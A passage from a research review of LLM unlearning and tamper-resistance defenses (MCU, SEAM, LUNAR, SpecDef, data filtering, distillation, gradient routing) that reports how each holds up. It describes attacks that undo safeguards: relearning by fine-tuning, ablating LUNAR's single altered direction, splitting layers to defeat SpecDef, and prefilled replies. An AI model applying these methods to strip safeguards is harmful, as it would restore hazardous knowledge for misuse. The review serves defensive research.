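Xiao and colleagues published their own method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), in May 2026. It builds on the observation that activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Principal component analysis ranks these directions by how much of the variation they account for. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first few directions, called dominant components, accounted for most of the variation on the forget set. Ordinary unlearning changed mainly these components, and relearning often reversed more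 than 90% of the change along them, but much less of the change along the minor components.

They derived an approximate formula for the share of the change that an attack reverses along component k:

$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where σ_k² is the variance along that component, T the number of retraining steps and c a constant. Suppose the dominant component has a variance of 100 and the minor one a variance of 1. An attack long enough to reverse 95% of the change along the dominant component would reverse only 3% along the minor one.

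By the same formula, an attack 100 times as long would also reverse 95% along the minor component, so the formula predicts a delay rather than permanent removal. Xiao and colleagues add that minor components mostly hold details of individual texts. If so, training on other texts, however long, would give no consistent signal for restoring them. Both arguments use a roughly linear approximation of the model's response to training, which is most accurate for small changes to the weights.

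MCU subtracts the dominant part of each activation h before computing the unlearning loss:

$$P(h) = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(h\cdot v_k)\,v_k$$

The vectors v_k are the average direction of the activations and the top K − 1 components. The loss pushes the model to change the minor part that remains. MCU can be added to RMU or to MLP Breaking, which makes the outputs of certain layers point in unrelated directions. It can also be combined with Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), a September 2025 technique that removes dominant components from the weight updates.

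Xiao and colleagues tested these combinations with Deeb and Roger's method, retraining on some facts and testing on others. The table gives accuracy before and after the retraining. The original model scored 57.6% in cybersecurity and 64.0% in biology.

| Unlearning method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8 → 53.9 | 28.0 → 48.7 |
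| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 |

In the last row, the attack restored only 9% of the lost biology accuracy and 18% of the lost cybersecurity accuracy, and the model's MMLU score fell by less than one point. TAR had achieved comparable resistance but did far more damage to the model.

But most of that resistance came from CIR. MCU alone lowered the scores after the attack by about one to four points, which could be noise because the test sets were small parts of Deeb and Roger's 785 questions. Adding MCU to CIR lowered the scores by a further three to eight points.

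Xiao and colleagues also emphasize the gap between scores before and after an attack, which overstates MCU's benefit. In cybersecurity, adding MCU to MLP Breaking and CIR shrank the gap from 17.0 points to 5.7. About half of that change came from a higher score before the attack, which is not an improvement in unlearning.

A control experiment supports their explanation. When they removed middle-ranked or random directions from the loss instead of the dominant ones, the cybersecurity score after the attack was 36.9% or 37.6%, compared with 31.6% for MCU. But the method can be sensitive to its settings. When they removed two directions instead of eight, the biology score after the attack rose from 26.4% to 36.7%, worse than CIR without MCU.

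No outside test of MCU seems to exist after five months. Xiao and colleagues did not release their unlearned models, so anyone wanting to test them would have to rebuild them first. They also left jailbreaks and quantization for future work. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, can accidentally restore unlearned knowledge. MCU's good results therefore show resistance to a narrow set of attacks run by its own developers.

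Their experiments count as an outside test of CIR, about eight months after its publication. With MLP Breaking and CIR, the attack restored 18% of the lost biology accuracy and 45% of the lost cybersecurity accuracy. With RMU and CIR, it restored more than half in both subjects. CIR helps, but how much depends on the unlearning method it is combined with.

### Making harmful training ruin the model

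SEAM, first published in May 2025, aims to make a successful attack useless. It trains the model so that learning harmful material also destroys its general ability. If an attacker takes one small step of size η on harmful text, the prediction error on harmless text changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{harmless}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{harmless}}\cdot g_{\text{harmful}}$$

where each g is the gradient of the error on that kind of text. Normally the two gradients agree in part, because all training on fluent text teaches some of the same skills. SEAM pushes them into opposition. Their product becomes negative, and every step towards harmful answers raises the error on harmless text.

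The opposition only matters if the attacker uses gradients. About a year after SEAM appeared, Kuo and colleagues got past it with directional ablation, which involves no harmful training, so their result doesn't test the claim about fine-tuning.

### LUNAR and the single direction

LUNAR, from February 2025, redirects the activations for forgotten material towards the region they occupy when the model can't answer a question. The model produces a polite "I don't know" where an RMU model would produce gibberish. LUNAR retrains only one weight matrix in one layer. Its developers reported that it scored 2.9 to 11.7 times better than earlier methods on a combined measure of forgetting and general ability, and that it resisted several attacks by people with access to the weights.

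An independent researcher later attacked a Llama 2 model from which LUNAR had removed facts about invented legal contracts. The difference between the original matrix and the altered one proved to be almost one-dimensional. A change of that kind has the form

$$\Delta W = s\,u\,v^{\top}$$

where u and v are vectors of length 1 and s is a number. For any input x, it adds s(v·x)u to the layer's output. The amount varies with the input but the direction is always u, so an attacker who removes u removes the unlearning.

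With the original model available for comparison, removing this direction brought back every forgotten answer. Without the original model, the researcher estimated the direction from the unlearned model's behavior and recovered 45% of the answers while keeping the text readable.

Another attack used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers without showing it any. Before the attack, the model gave the forgotten answer on about 5% of single tries and at least once in 16 tries for about 30% of the questions. If every question had leaked equally often, 16 independent tries would have recovered the answers to about 56% of them (1 − 0.95¹⁶), so the leaks were concentrated in some questions. After five passes of training, single tries succeeded 60% of the time. The reward compared each reply with the correct answer, which gave the model some information that a real attacker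 might not have. Directional ablation is the stronger evidence because it involves no such feedback.

The write-up of the attack mentions the resistance of minor components, which Xiao and colleagues reported in May 2026, so the lag between LUNAR and the attack was probably at least 15 months. The attack was tested on one model with one altered layer and a small set of artificial facts, and applying LUNAR to several layers might make it harder to undo. But the weakness was simple, so the long lag probably reflects a lack of attention more than the difficulty of the attack.

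### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because each uses its own models and attacks. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used eight methods to unlearn the same biology material from the same Llama 3 model. They saved each model at eight points during unlearning and added the second TAR model released by TAR's developers, for 65 models in all. Five of their attacks changed only the prompt, and six changed the activations or weights.

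They rated each method before the attacks with an unlearning score:

$$S = \frac{(\text{drop in WMDP accuracy}) - (\text{drop in general ability})}{\text{original WMDP accuracy} - \text{accuracy from guessing}}$$

General ability is a weighted average of three tests, with written conversation counting for half. Representation rerouting (RR), also known as circuit breaking, lowered WMDP accuracy by 44 points and general ability by about one. Its score was (44 − 1)/(70 − 25), or 0.96, where 1 is ideal. TAR lowered WMDP accuracy by 42 points but also lowered general ability by 38, so it scored 0.09.

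The table gives the unlearning score and the percentage of WMDP biology questions answered correctly for the best version of each method. The recovery fraction is for the strongest attack on the activations or weights.

| Method | Unlearning score | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 70 | 75 | 71 | – |
| RR | 0.96 | 26 | 28 | 66 | 91% |
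| ELM | 0.95 | 24 | 38 | 71 | 102% |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 31 | 32 | 64 | 85% |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26 | 34 | 57 | 70% |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 29 | 30 | 65 | 88% |
| RMU with adversarial training | 0.73 | 32 | 39 | 64 | 84% |
| Gradient difference | 0.17 | 25 | 27 | 67 | 93% |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28 | 29 | 36 | 19% |

RR looked nearly perfect before tampering. Every fine-tuning attack used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. A single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

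Some of the attacks trained on the forget set, so part of the gains may have come from teaching the model the material again. The tampering attacks raised the original model's score by only one point, which suggests that they taught little. This control is imperfect, because a model that already knows the material has less to learn from it. Still, the gains were very large for only 16 steps of training.

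TAR was the exception again. Only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its score by more than ten points, though this doesn't quite match the eight-point rise in the summary results. Che and colleagues call its resistance unremarkable because the model wrote so poorly, scoring 0.12 for conversation compared with 0.78 for the original. That judgment is right for a developer choosing a model to release, but damage alone can't explain TAR's resistance, because gradient difference left the model just as incoherent and didn't protect it at all.

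In the study, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute also contributed a prompt attack that it kept secret from the researchers who had built the unlearned models, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Providers of closed models, whose customers can only send prompts, can therefore use a short fine-tuning test as a cautious estimate of what unknown prompts might extract, with less effort than an extensive search for jailbreaks.

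All the models descended from one Llama model, so the ranking may not hold for others. The study wasn't fully independent, since its team included developers of RepNoise and ELM, but their involvement makes the result more credible because the result counts against their own methods.

### Relearning at five speeds

Rosati and colleagues tested how ten defenses held up when the attacker changed the learning rate. Rosati had also led the work on RepNoise, one of the defenses tested. One of the ten was a model whose developers had filtered its training data, which is a different approach from unlearning. The table shows some of the others, with the average number of steps until the model scored 60% on WMDP biology, or its score after 510 steps if it never reached 60%.

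| Defense | Score before attack | Slowest rate | Second-slowest rate | Fastest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 93 steps | 30 steps | 10 steps |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 steps | 33 steps | 20 steps |
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% | 40 steps | 23 steps |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 46.8% | 40 steps | 33 steps |
| NPO with SAM | 27.5% | 45.6% | 73 steps | 63 steps |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% | 126 steps | 66 steps |

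A tester who used only the slowest rate would conclude that TAR resisted relearning for 510 steps, but at the next rate it failed in about 126. None of the unlearning methods prevented relearning at every rate. TAR slowed it down, and at the two faster rates in the table relearning took four to seven times as many steps as it did with the unprotected model, but the attack was still short.

To reach the 60% target, every model had to beat the unprotected model's starting score of 48.2%. Some of the improvement must therefore have come from new learning or from practice with the test format. The counts measure how quickly an attacker gets a model that does well on WMDP, not how much old knowledge survived. By the easier standard of 48.2%, RMU had already failed at the slowest rate, while RepNoise, SAM and TAR had not.

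The paper also offers a theory of what defenses of this kind can achieve. For a smooth, bowl-shaped error surface, the best training method that uses only gradients is guaranteed to come within ε of the lowest error after about

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2}{\epsilon}} - 1$$

steps, where θ₀ is the starting point, θ_* the solution and L the sharpest curvature. A defender could make the distance longer, but fine-tuning rarely has to move a trained model far. Rosati and colleagues therefore concentrated on curvature.

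SpecDef greatly enlarges some of the numbers inside the model and adds layers that cancel the effect on the output. Suppose a tiny model computes y = b·a·x with a = 1 and b = 2. Setting a to 1,000 and b to 0.002 gives the same answers, but the error now curves a million times more sharply as b changes, so training steps of ordinary size overshoot by far. On Llama-3.1-8B, SpecDef with a high enough multiplier made training collapse at all five learning rates tested, while leaving the model's ordinary performance almost unchanged.

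The paper then reports how to break it. An attacker who understands the defense can spread the enlarged values over more layers, which makes the model trainable again. If the largest value is M, dividing each affected layer into k layers lowers it to

$$M^{1/k}$$

With M at one billion and k at 4, the largest value falls to about 178. The attack makes the model bigger. For a small model with protection in every layer, it required up to ten times as many parameters and raised memory use from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes, which an ordinary gaming computer can handle. The paper that introduced SpecDef also reported this break, so the lag is zero days. SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, so it would suit only developers who want nobody to adapt their model.

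Rosati and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, this weakness extends to a broad class of defenses that work by slowing training. They conclude that such defenses can prevent accidents and deter attackers with little skill or money, but can't offer security against determined ones. The proof doesn't cover a method that actually removes the knowledge, since its protection wouldn't depend on slowing training.

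### Twenty-one models and nine attacks

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) extended the search over settings to refusals. They attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways each. The models had up to eight billion parameters and included five versions of Llama 3 with extra defenses. For each model and attack, an automated search tried 40 configurations, or more than 7,500 in total. It kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%.

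Hossain and colleagues graded replies to harmful requests with StrongREJECT, which gives a score from 0 to 1 based on how compliant, specific and convincing a reply is. At least one attack raised every model's score above 0.74. The five defended models included ones protected by TAR and circuit breaking, and Hossain and colleagues used the weights that the defenses' developers had released.

The limit on lost ability addresses a problem with several earlier tests. Without it, the search sometimes picked models that scored as harmful but had lost much of the ability that would make their help dangerous. However, the limit is fairly loose and relies on a sample of 560 questions.

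TamperBench measures refusals, so it gives no recovery fraction for any unlearning method. Its results do fit a pattern that Hossain and colleagues cite from an earlier review. Developers of tampering defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers have found that the best defenses last several hundred steps.

### What unlearning changes inside the model

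The other shared tests measure what an attacker can get out of a model. TRIAGE, published in September 2026, examines what unlearning did to the model in the first place. Ataee and Triantafillou applied it to 12 methods, using four models and three benchmarks. Their main measure, Concept Fisher, estimates how sensitive the prediction error on a set of texts C is to each weight:

$$F_i(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

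They compute this before and after unlearning and report the overall percentage change for the forget set, for harmless text from the same field, and for general text. Ideally, only the figure for the forget set would change much.

TRIAGE sorts the results into four classes. A "no-op" update hardly changes anything. A "partially localized" update affects the forget set most, while a "collateral dominant" update affects related harmless text at least as much as the forget set. A "globally destructive" update affects general text about as much as the forget set. The table gives the changes for three methods applied to Llama-3.1-8B with WMDP.

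| Method | Forget set | Related harmless text | General text | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% | Partially localized |
| Adaptive RMU | 6.43% | 6.62% | 0.50% | Collateral dominant |
| Obliviate | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.93% | No-op |

The labels are less certain than they look. RMU and Adaptive RMU have different labels, but for both, the gap between the first two columns is smaller than the margin of error for related text. Obliviate is labeled a no-op even though it made the model about 1.7 times as uncertain about the next word in general text.

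RMU left the model's predictions on general text unchanged but made the model about a hundred times as uncertain on harmless text about biology and computing. That damage helps explain why training on harmless text from the same field undoes RMU so well, since the training repairs predictions that unlearning had disrupted.

Such repairs can make the results of a relearning test hard to interpret. A badly damaged model may score 25% on WMDP because it can no longer handle the questions, and retraining on almost any fluent text may raise the score by making it competent again. If hazardous knowledge returns with that competence, the unlearning has still failed. But some of the rise may come from the model regaining the ordinary reasoning it needs to rule out wrong options. This may have happened with the gradient difference model that Che and colleagues tested, which could barely hold a conversation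 before an attack raised its WMDP score from 25% to 67%. Measuring general ability before and after the attack would show how much of it the attack had restored.

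## Filtering the training data instead: the comparison case

A rise in an unlearned model's score is easier to interpret alongside the score of a model that never learned the subject. Deeb and Roger thought such a model would be too expensive to train for biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several for *Deep Ignorance* by removing text related to biological threats from the data before pretraining. They then fine-tuned the models on such text and tested them with WMDP biology questions, as others had done with unlearned models.

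A model trained on filtered data should have no hidden knowledge of the filtered material in its weights. If fine-tuning raises its score, it has learned some answers from the attacker's text, or at least learned to guess better. An unlearned model that improves much faster under the same attack probably still had the knowledge.

Each training run in the comparison took about 15,600 GPU-hours, whereas unlearning the Harry Potter novels had taken about one GPU-hour. The computing contract for all the runs cost $476,000.

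### How the filter works

The filter has two stages, starting with a word search. A language model extracted scientific keywords from papers in the WMDP biology forget set, and O'Brien and colleagues kept the 6,178 terms that had at least 40% of their occurrences in such papers. If a document contains two or more of these terms, a small classifier checks whether it concerns the unwanted subject. More than 91% of documents contain fewer than two and skip this slower second stage. Building and running both stages added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

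In a test on labelled documents, the word search caught 98% of the unwanted ones, but 42% to 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless, depending on the test set.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The "strong filter" discarded every document that the word search flagged, about 8% of the data in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase. The "weak filter" did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase and discarded about 5% of the data there. The researchers trained a third model on the unfiltered data.

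The filter was well matched to the test because its keywords came from the forget set, which includes papers the WMDP team used to write its questions. A developer who has no such papers on the danger they want to filter out would probably do worse.

### What an ignorant model scores

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. Three large models given only the answer options scored between 50% and 55%. The researchers therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three had guessed correctly, which left 868.

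They also built a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. It scores each answer a separately as a continuation of the question q, and the highest score counts as its choice:

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|}\log p(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$$

Here |a| is the answer's length and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. Dividing by the length keeps short answers from scoring higher just because they are short.

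| Training data | All WMDP biology questions | Shortcut questions removed | Answers scored separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering hardly changed general ability, measured as the average of four standard tests. The filtered models' answers, scored separately, were about as accurate as guessing.

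On the full set of questions, though, the filtered models scored about 40%, roughly ten points more than RMU models usually do. This suggests that a model that never learned the subject would score higher than about 25% on this test, because it can still read the options and use the clues in them. RMU disrupts the model's processing so badly that it can't do even that. The ten-point gap is only a rough guide to the effect of this disruption, because the models differ and the filter probably missed some relevant text.

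It also affects the recovery fractions for unlearned models, since roughly the first ten points an attack restores may come only from better guessing. Łucki and colleagues' best attacks on RMU restored far more.

A filtered model might also do badly because the filter removed examples of multiple-choice questions. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues further trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 99,000 such questions from other subjects. Both improved by about two points, so having seen too few such questions in training doesn't explain the gap between them.

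### Ten thousand steps of retraining

For comparison, the researchers protected copies of the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, both alone and combined with latent adversarial training. Latent adversarial training perturbs a model's activations to bring out the unwanted behaviour and trains the model to resist it.

O'Brien and colleagues chose circuit breaking because Che and colleagues had rated it highly, although that rating mostly reflected how the model did before tampering. They left out TAR, which had resisted the attacks in Che and colleagues' study far better, because they considered it resource-intensive and delicate and because of its side effects. Those are good reasons for a developer to avoid TAR, but without the comparison we don't know how much longer a filtered model would withstand tampering than a model trained with TAR.

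The main attack trained each model on the WMDP forget papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, which is ten times as many steps as in Qi and colleagues' attacks on TAR. The researchers ran the attack four times per model, twice changing all the weights and twice using LoRA. Each run took about 17 hours on two GPUs.

The filtered models resisted this attack better than the others. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold advantage over existing methods, though this figure relies partly on attacks that other teams had run on other models. Filtered models can still learn from the attack text, so resistance here means that they learn from it slowly. A recovery fraction would be misleading for these models because no knowledge had been removed from them.

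The clearest result comes from training the models on Wikipedia text, which contains little about biological threats. The filtered models' scores did not change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working, so the circuit-broken model must still have held the answers in its weights.

The researchers also attacked the weakly filtered model with 80,000 of the documents their classifier had rated most hazardous in the final phase. These raised the score less than the same amount of text from the WMDP papers did, but an attacker with everything the filter had removed would probably do better.

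One attack worked surprisingly well on the filtered models. It perturbs a model's activations so that the model answers 32 practice questions correctly, then applies the same perturbation to new questions. This raised multiple-choice accuracy, but not when the model scored each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the perturbation made the model better at exploiting clues in the options. If so, a similar attack on an unlearned model could appear to recover knowledge when part of the gain comes from better guessing.

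They concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more. They expect good training text to be harder to get, and cite what WMDP cost to make. But that figure covers the test questions, which an attacker doesn't need. It remains unknown how much effort it would take to assemble text on truly dangerous subjects, or how well training on it would work.

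### What a filtered model can still do

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by having another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asking models those questions with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well with the abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, because it disrupts the model's handling of the subject wherever the information comes from. But no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

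This matters most for a model that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool directly, so the model might add little. That argument holds for looking up a single fact, but it is weaker if the model can explain or combine what it finds.

The researchers also tried combining filtering with training on false biology. They had a language model rewrite the forget papers with errors, then mixed the results into the final phase of training. This gave no convincing benefit and often raised the models' WMDP scores. They suspect that even false text about biology made the models better at guessing.

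Filtering seems better at keeping knowledge out of a model than at preventing harmful behaviour. The researchers tested two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from another team, which had filtered toxic and harmful text out of one model's training data. After full fine-tuning on harmful requests, the unfiltered model scored 0.55 for harmful compliance and the filtered one 0.56. When the prompt contained examples of a model complying, the filtered model complied more, scoring 0.85 compared with 0.67 for the unfiltered one. Their explanation is that answering a technical question takes precise facts found in few documents, while complying with a request takes only a style of response that a model can learn anywhere.

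*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports a similar weakness that attackers can exploit without retraining the model. It tests SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers built safety into its original training. Malicious instructions combined with a prefilled start to the reply substantially increased the rate of harmful responses across the models tested, as did directional ablation of refusal. These results don't contradict the WMDP results, because they measure whether a model will answer rather than what it knows about biology. But they show that filtering alone won't make a model refuse.

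The evidence on filtering out technical knowledge is also mixed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026), a review that shares several authors with *Deep Ignorance*, cites a report that one filter was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. It also cites work in which filtering out narrow scientific topics did not produce a durable safeguard. The review suggests that filtering works best on whole fields and that results depend on the details of the filter, which developers often don't publish.

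It is also unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from each text, need stricter filters. Barez and colleagues' objection about recombining harmless facts also applies, since no filter would remove those facts. The models in *Deep Ignorance* are a poor test of this because the researchers stopped improving the unfiltered one once it could answer only about half of the WMDP biology questions, while an eight-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.1 scores 72%.

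### Distilling an unlearned model into a new one

Filtering comes too late for a developer who has already trained a model on everything. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tried to get a similar result afterwards. In distillation, one model (the student) trains to reproduce the next-word probabilities of another (the teacher). For each word, the student minimises

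$$\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where p_i is the probability the teacher gives to token i and q_i is the student's. The sum is zero when the two models agree exactly.

Their first experiment shows why unlearning is so easy to undo. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two models' outputs were almost identical, even on Korean text. A third model, starting from random weights, also learned to imitate the English-only one.

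All three models now behaved alike but differed when retrained on Korean. The formerly bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the student with random starting weights was about as slow as the model that had never seen Korean. The researchers got the same pattern when they removed multiplication and division from a model that could do arithmetic. In both cases, the student that started from random weights had never held the ability, and neither had its teacher. So even perfect behaviour after unlearning is weak evidence of what the weights still hold.

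In practice the teacher would be an unlearned model. Lee and colleagues used gradient difference, RMU or a method that makes the model maximally uncertain to unlearn either Korean or multiplication and division. They then distilled each unlearned model into a student with random weights. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. RMU gave a weaker result in arithmetic, where it had also been worse at removing one skill while keeping the other.

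Training a student from nothing costs about as much as training the original model, so Lee and colleagues also tried a partial reset, which they call UNDO. It shrinks the unlearned model's weights θ and adds random noise N:

$$\theta_{\text{reset}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

If α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, a weight of 0.8 with a noise value of 0.5 becomes 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.35. Distillation then repairs the damaged model. With a larger α, less of the old network remains, so relearning is slower but the repair takes more compute.

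At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute that retraining took. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. But UNDO takes more compute than filtering from the start, because it requires a full training run and then most of another, while filtering adds only a little to a single run. The extra compute is much smaller if the developer was going to distill the model anyway, as many do to make a version that is cheaper to run.

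The evidence on hazardous knowledge is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Google's two-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B and tested it against seven relearning attacks. UNDO slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity, but MMLU accuracy fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods balanced resistance and general ability about as well. The researchers blame insufficient training, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original data contained.

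They also used an α of 0.25 with no noise, so every weight kept three quarters of its value. The resulting network was still far from a fresh one, so much of the old knowledge could have survived. The good results with Korean and arithmetic therefore may not carry over to WMDP with a practical amount of compute.

### Confining a subject to parameters that can be deleted

Both filtering and distillation try to produce a network in which the knowledge was never present. Gradient routing lets the model learn it, but only in a known place. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method ten months before *Deep Ignorance*. During training, a mask m decides which parts of the network can learn from each piece of text:

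$$a' = m\,a + (1-m)\,\text{stop}(a)$$

Here a is an activation, and stop(a) has the same value but blocks the training signal. The model's output is therefore the same whether m is 1 or 0, but when m = 0, the text can't change the weights through that activation. The developer directs the training signal from text on the unwanted subject to a reserved group of neurons, then deletes those neurons after training.

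The first language test used a tiny model trained on children's stories, with forests and trees as the unwanted subject. After deleting the reserved neurons, the researchers retrained the model on 64 forest stories. Filtering resisted this retraining best when the developer had labelled every forest story. Gradient routing did about as well as RMU once the researchers allowed for the general damage it had caused. When some labels were missing, gradient routing did better than filtering.

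Cloud and colleagues attribute this to what they call absorption. Once the reserved neurons have learned about forests, they also help predict unlabelled forest stories. The rest of the network then makes fewer errors on those stories, so training teaches it less about the subject. Filtering has no such effect, and the model learns from every document the filter misses.

Absorption would be valuable for hazardous biology, where nobody can label every relevant text, but the evidence at larger scale is modest. Cloud and colleagues routed only 20 virology-related words in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting the reserved neurons raised the prediction error by 1.69 on the WMDP biology papers and by 1.94 on general text, so at first it harmed general ability more than biology knowledge.

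They repaired the model with a little general training and then retrained it on two of the WMDP biology papers. The error remained 0.18 above its original level on other WMDP biology papers and 0.03 above on general text. This error is a logarithm, so the model was about 20% more uncertain about each word of those other papers and 3% more uncertain about general text. The difference is real but small, and retraining on two papers is a very weak attack.

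The masking is simple and, according to Cloud and colleagues, efficient. The larger drawback is that the developer must use it throughout the original training, so it can't fix a finished model. It also reduced performance on the material they wanted to keep, and the loss grew when they routed more text.

Two later methods address some of these weaknesses. One is a variant from *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) that reserves a fixed set of parameters for the unwanted subject. In a model trained on Wikipedia, it removed biology with less damage to other knowledge than filtering out either biology articles alone or biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science articles together. Its advantage is also greatest when the labels contain errors. Unlabelled text on the unwanted subject mainly changed the reserved parameters, which is consistent with absorption.

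*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) presents GRAM, which puts each restricted subject in a separate module. With filtering, a developer needs a separate full training run for each version of a model, such as one for the public and one for vetted biologists. GRAM needs only one run, after which the developer can delete the modules that a given version shouldn't have. The resulting models had abilities close to those of models trained on filtered data. For both approaches, resistance to adversarial fine-tuning increased with model size, which is encouraging for filtering too, since *Deep Ignorance* had tested only one size.
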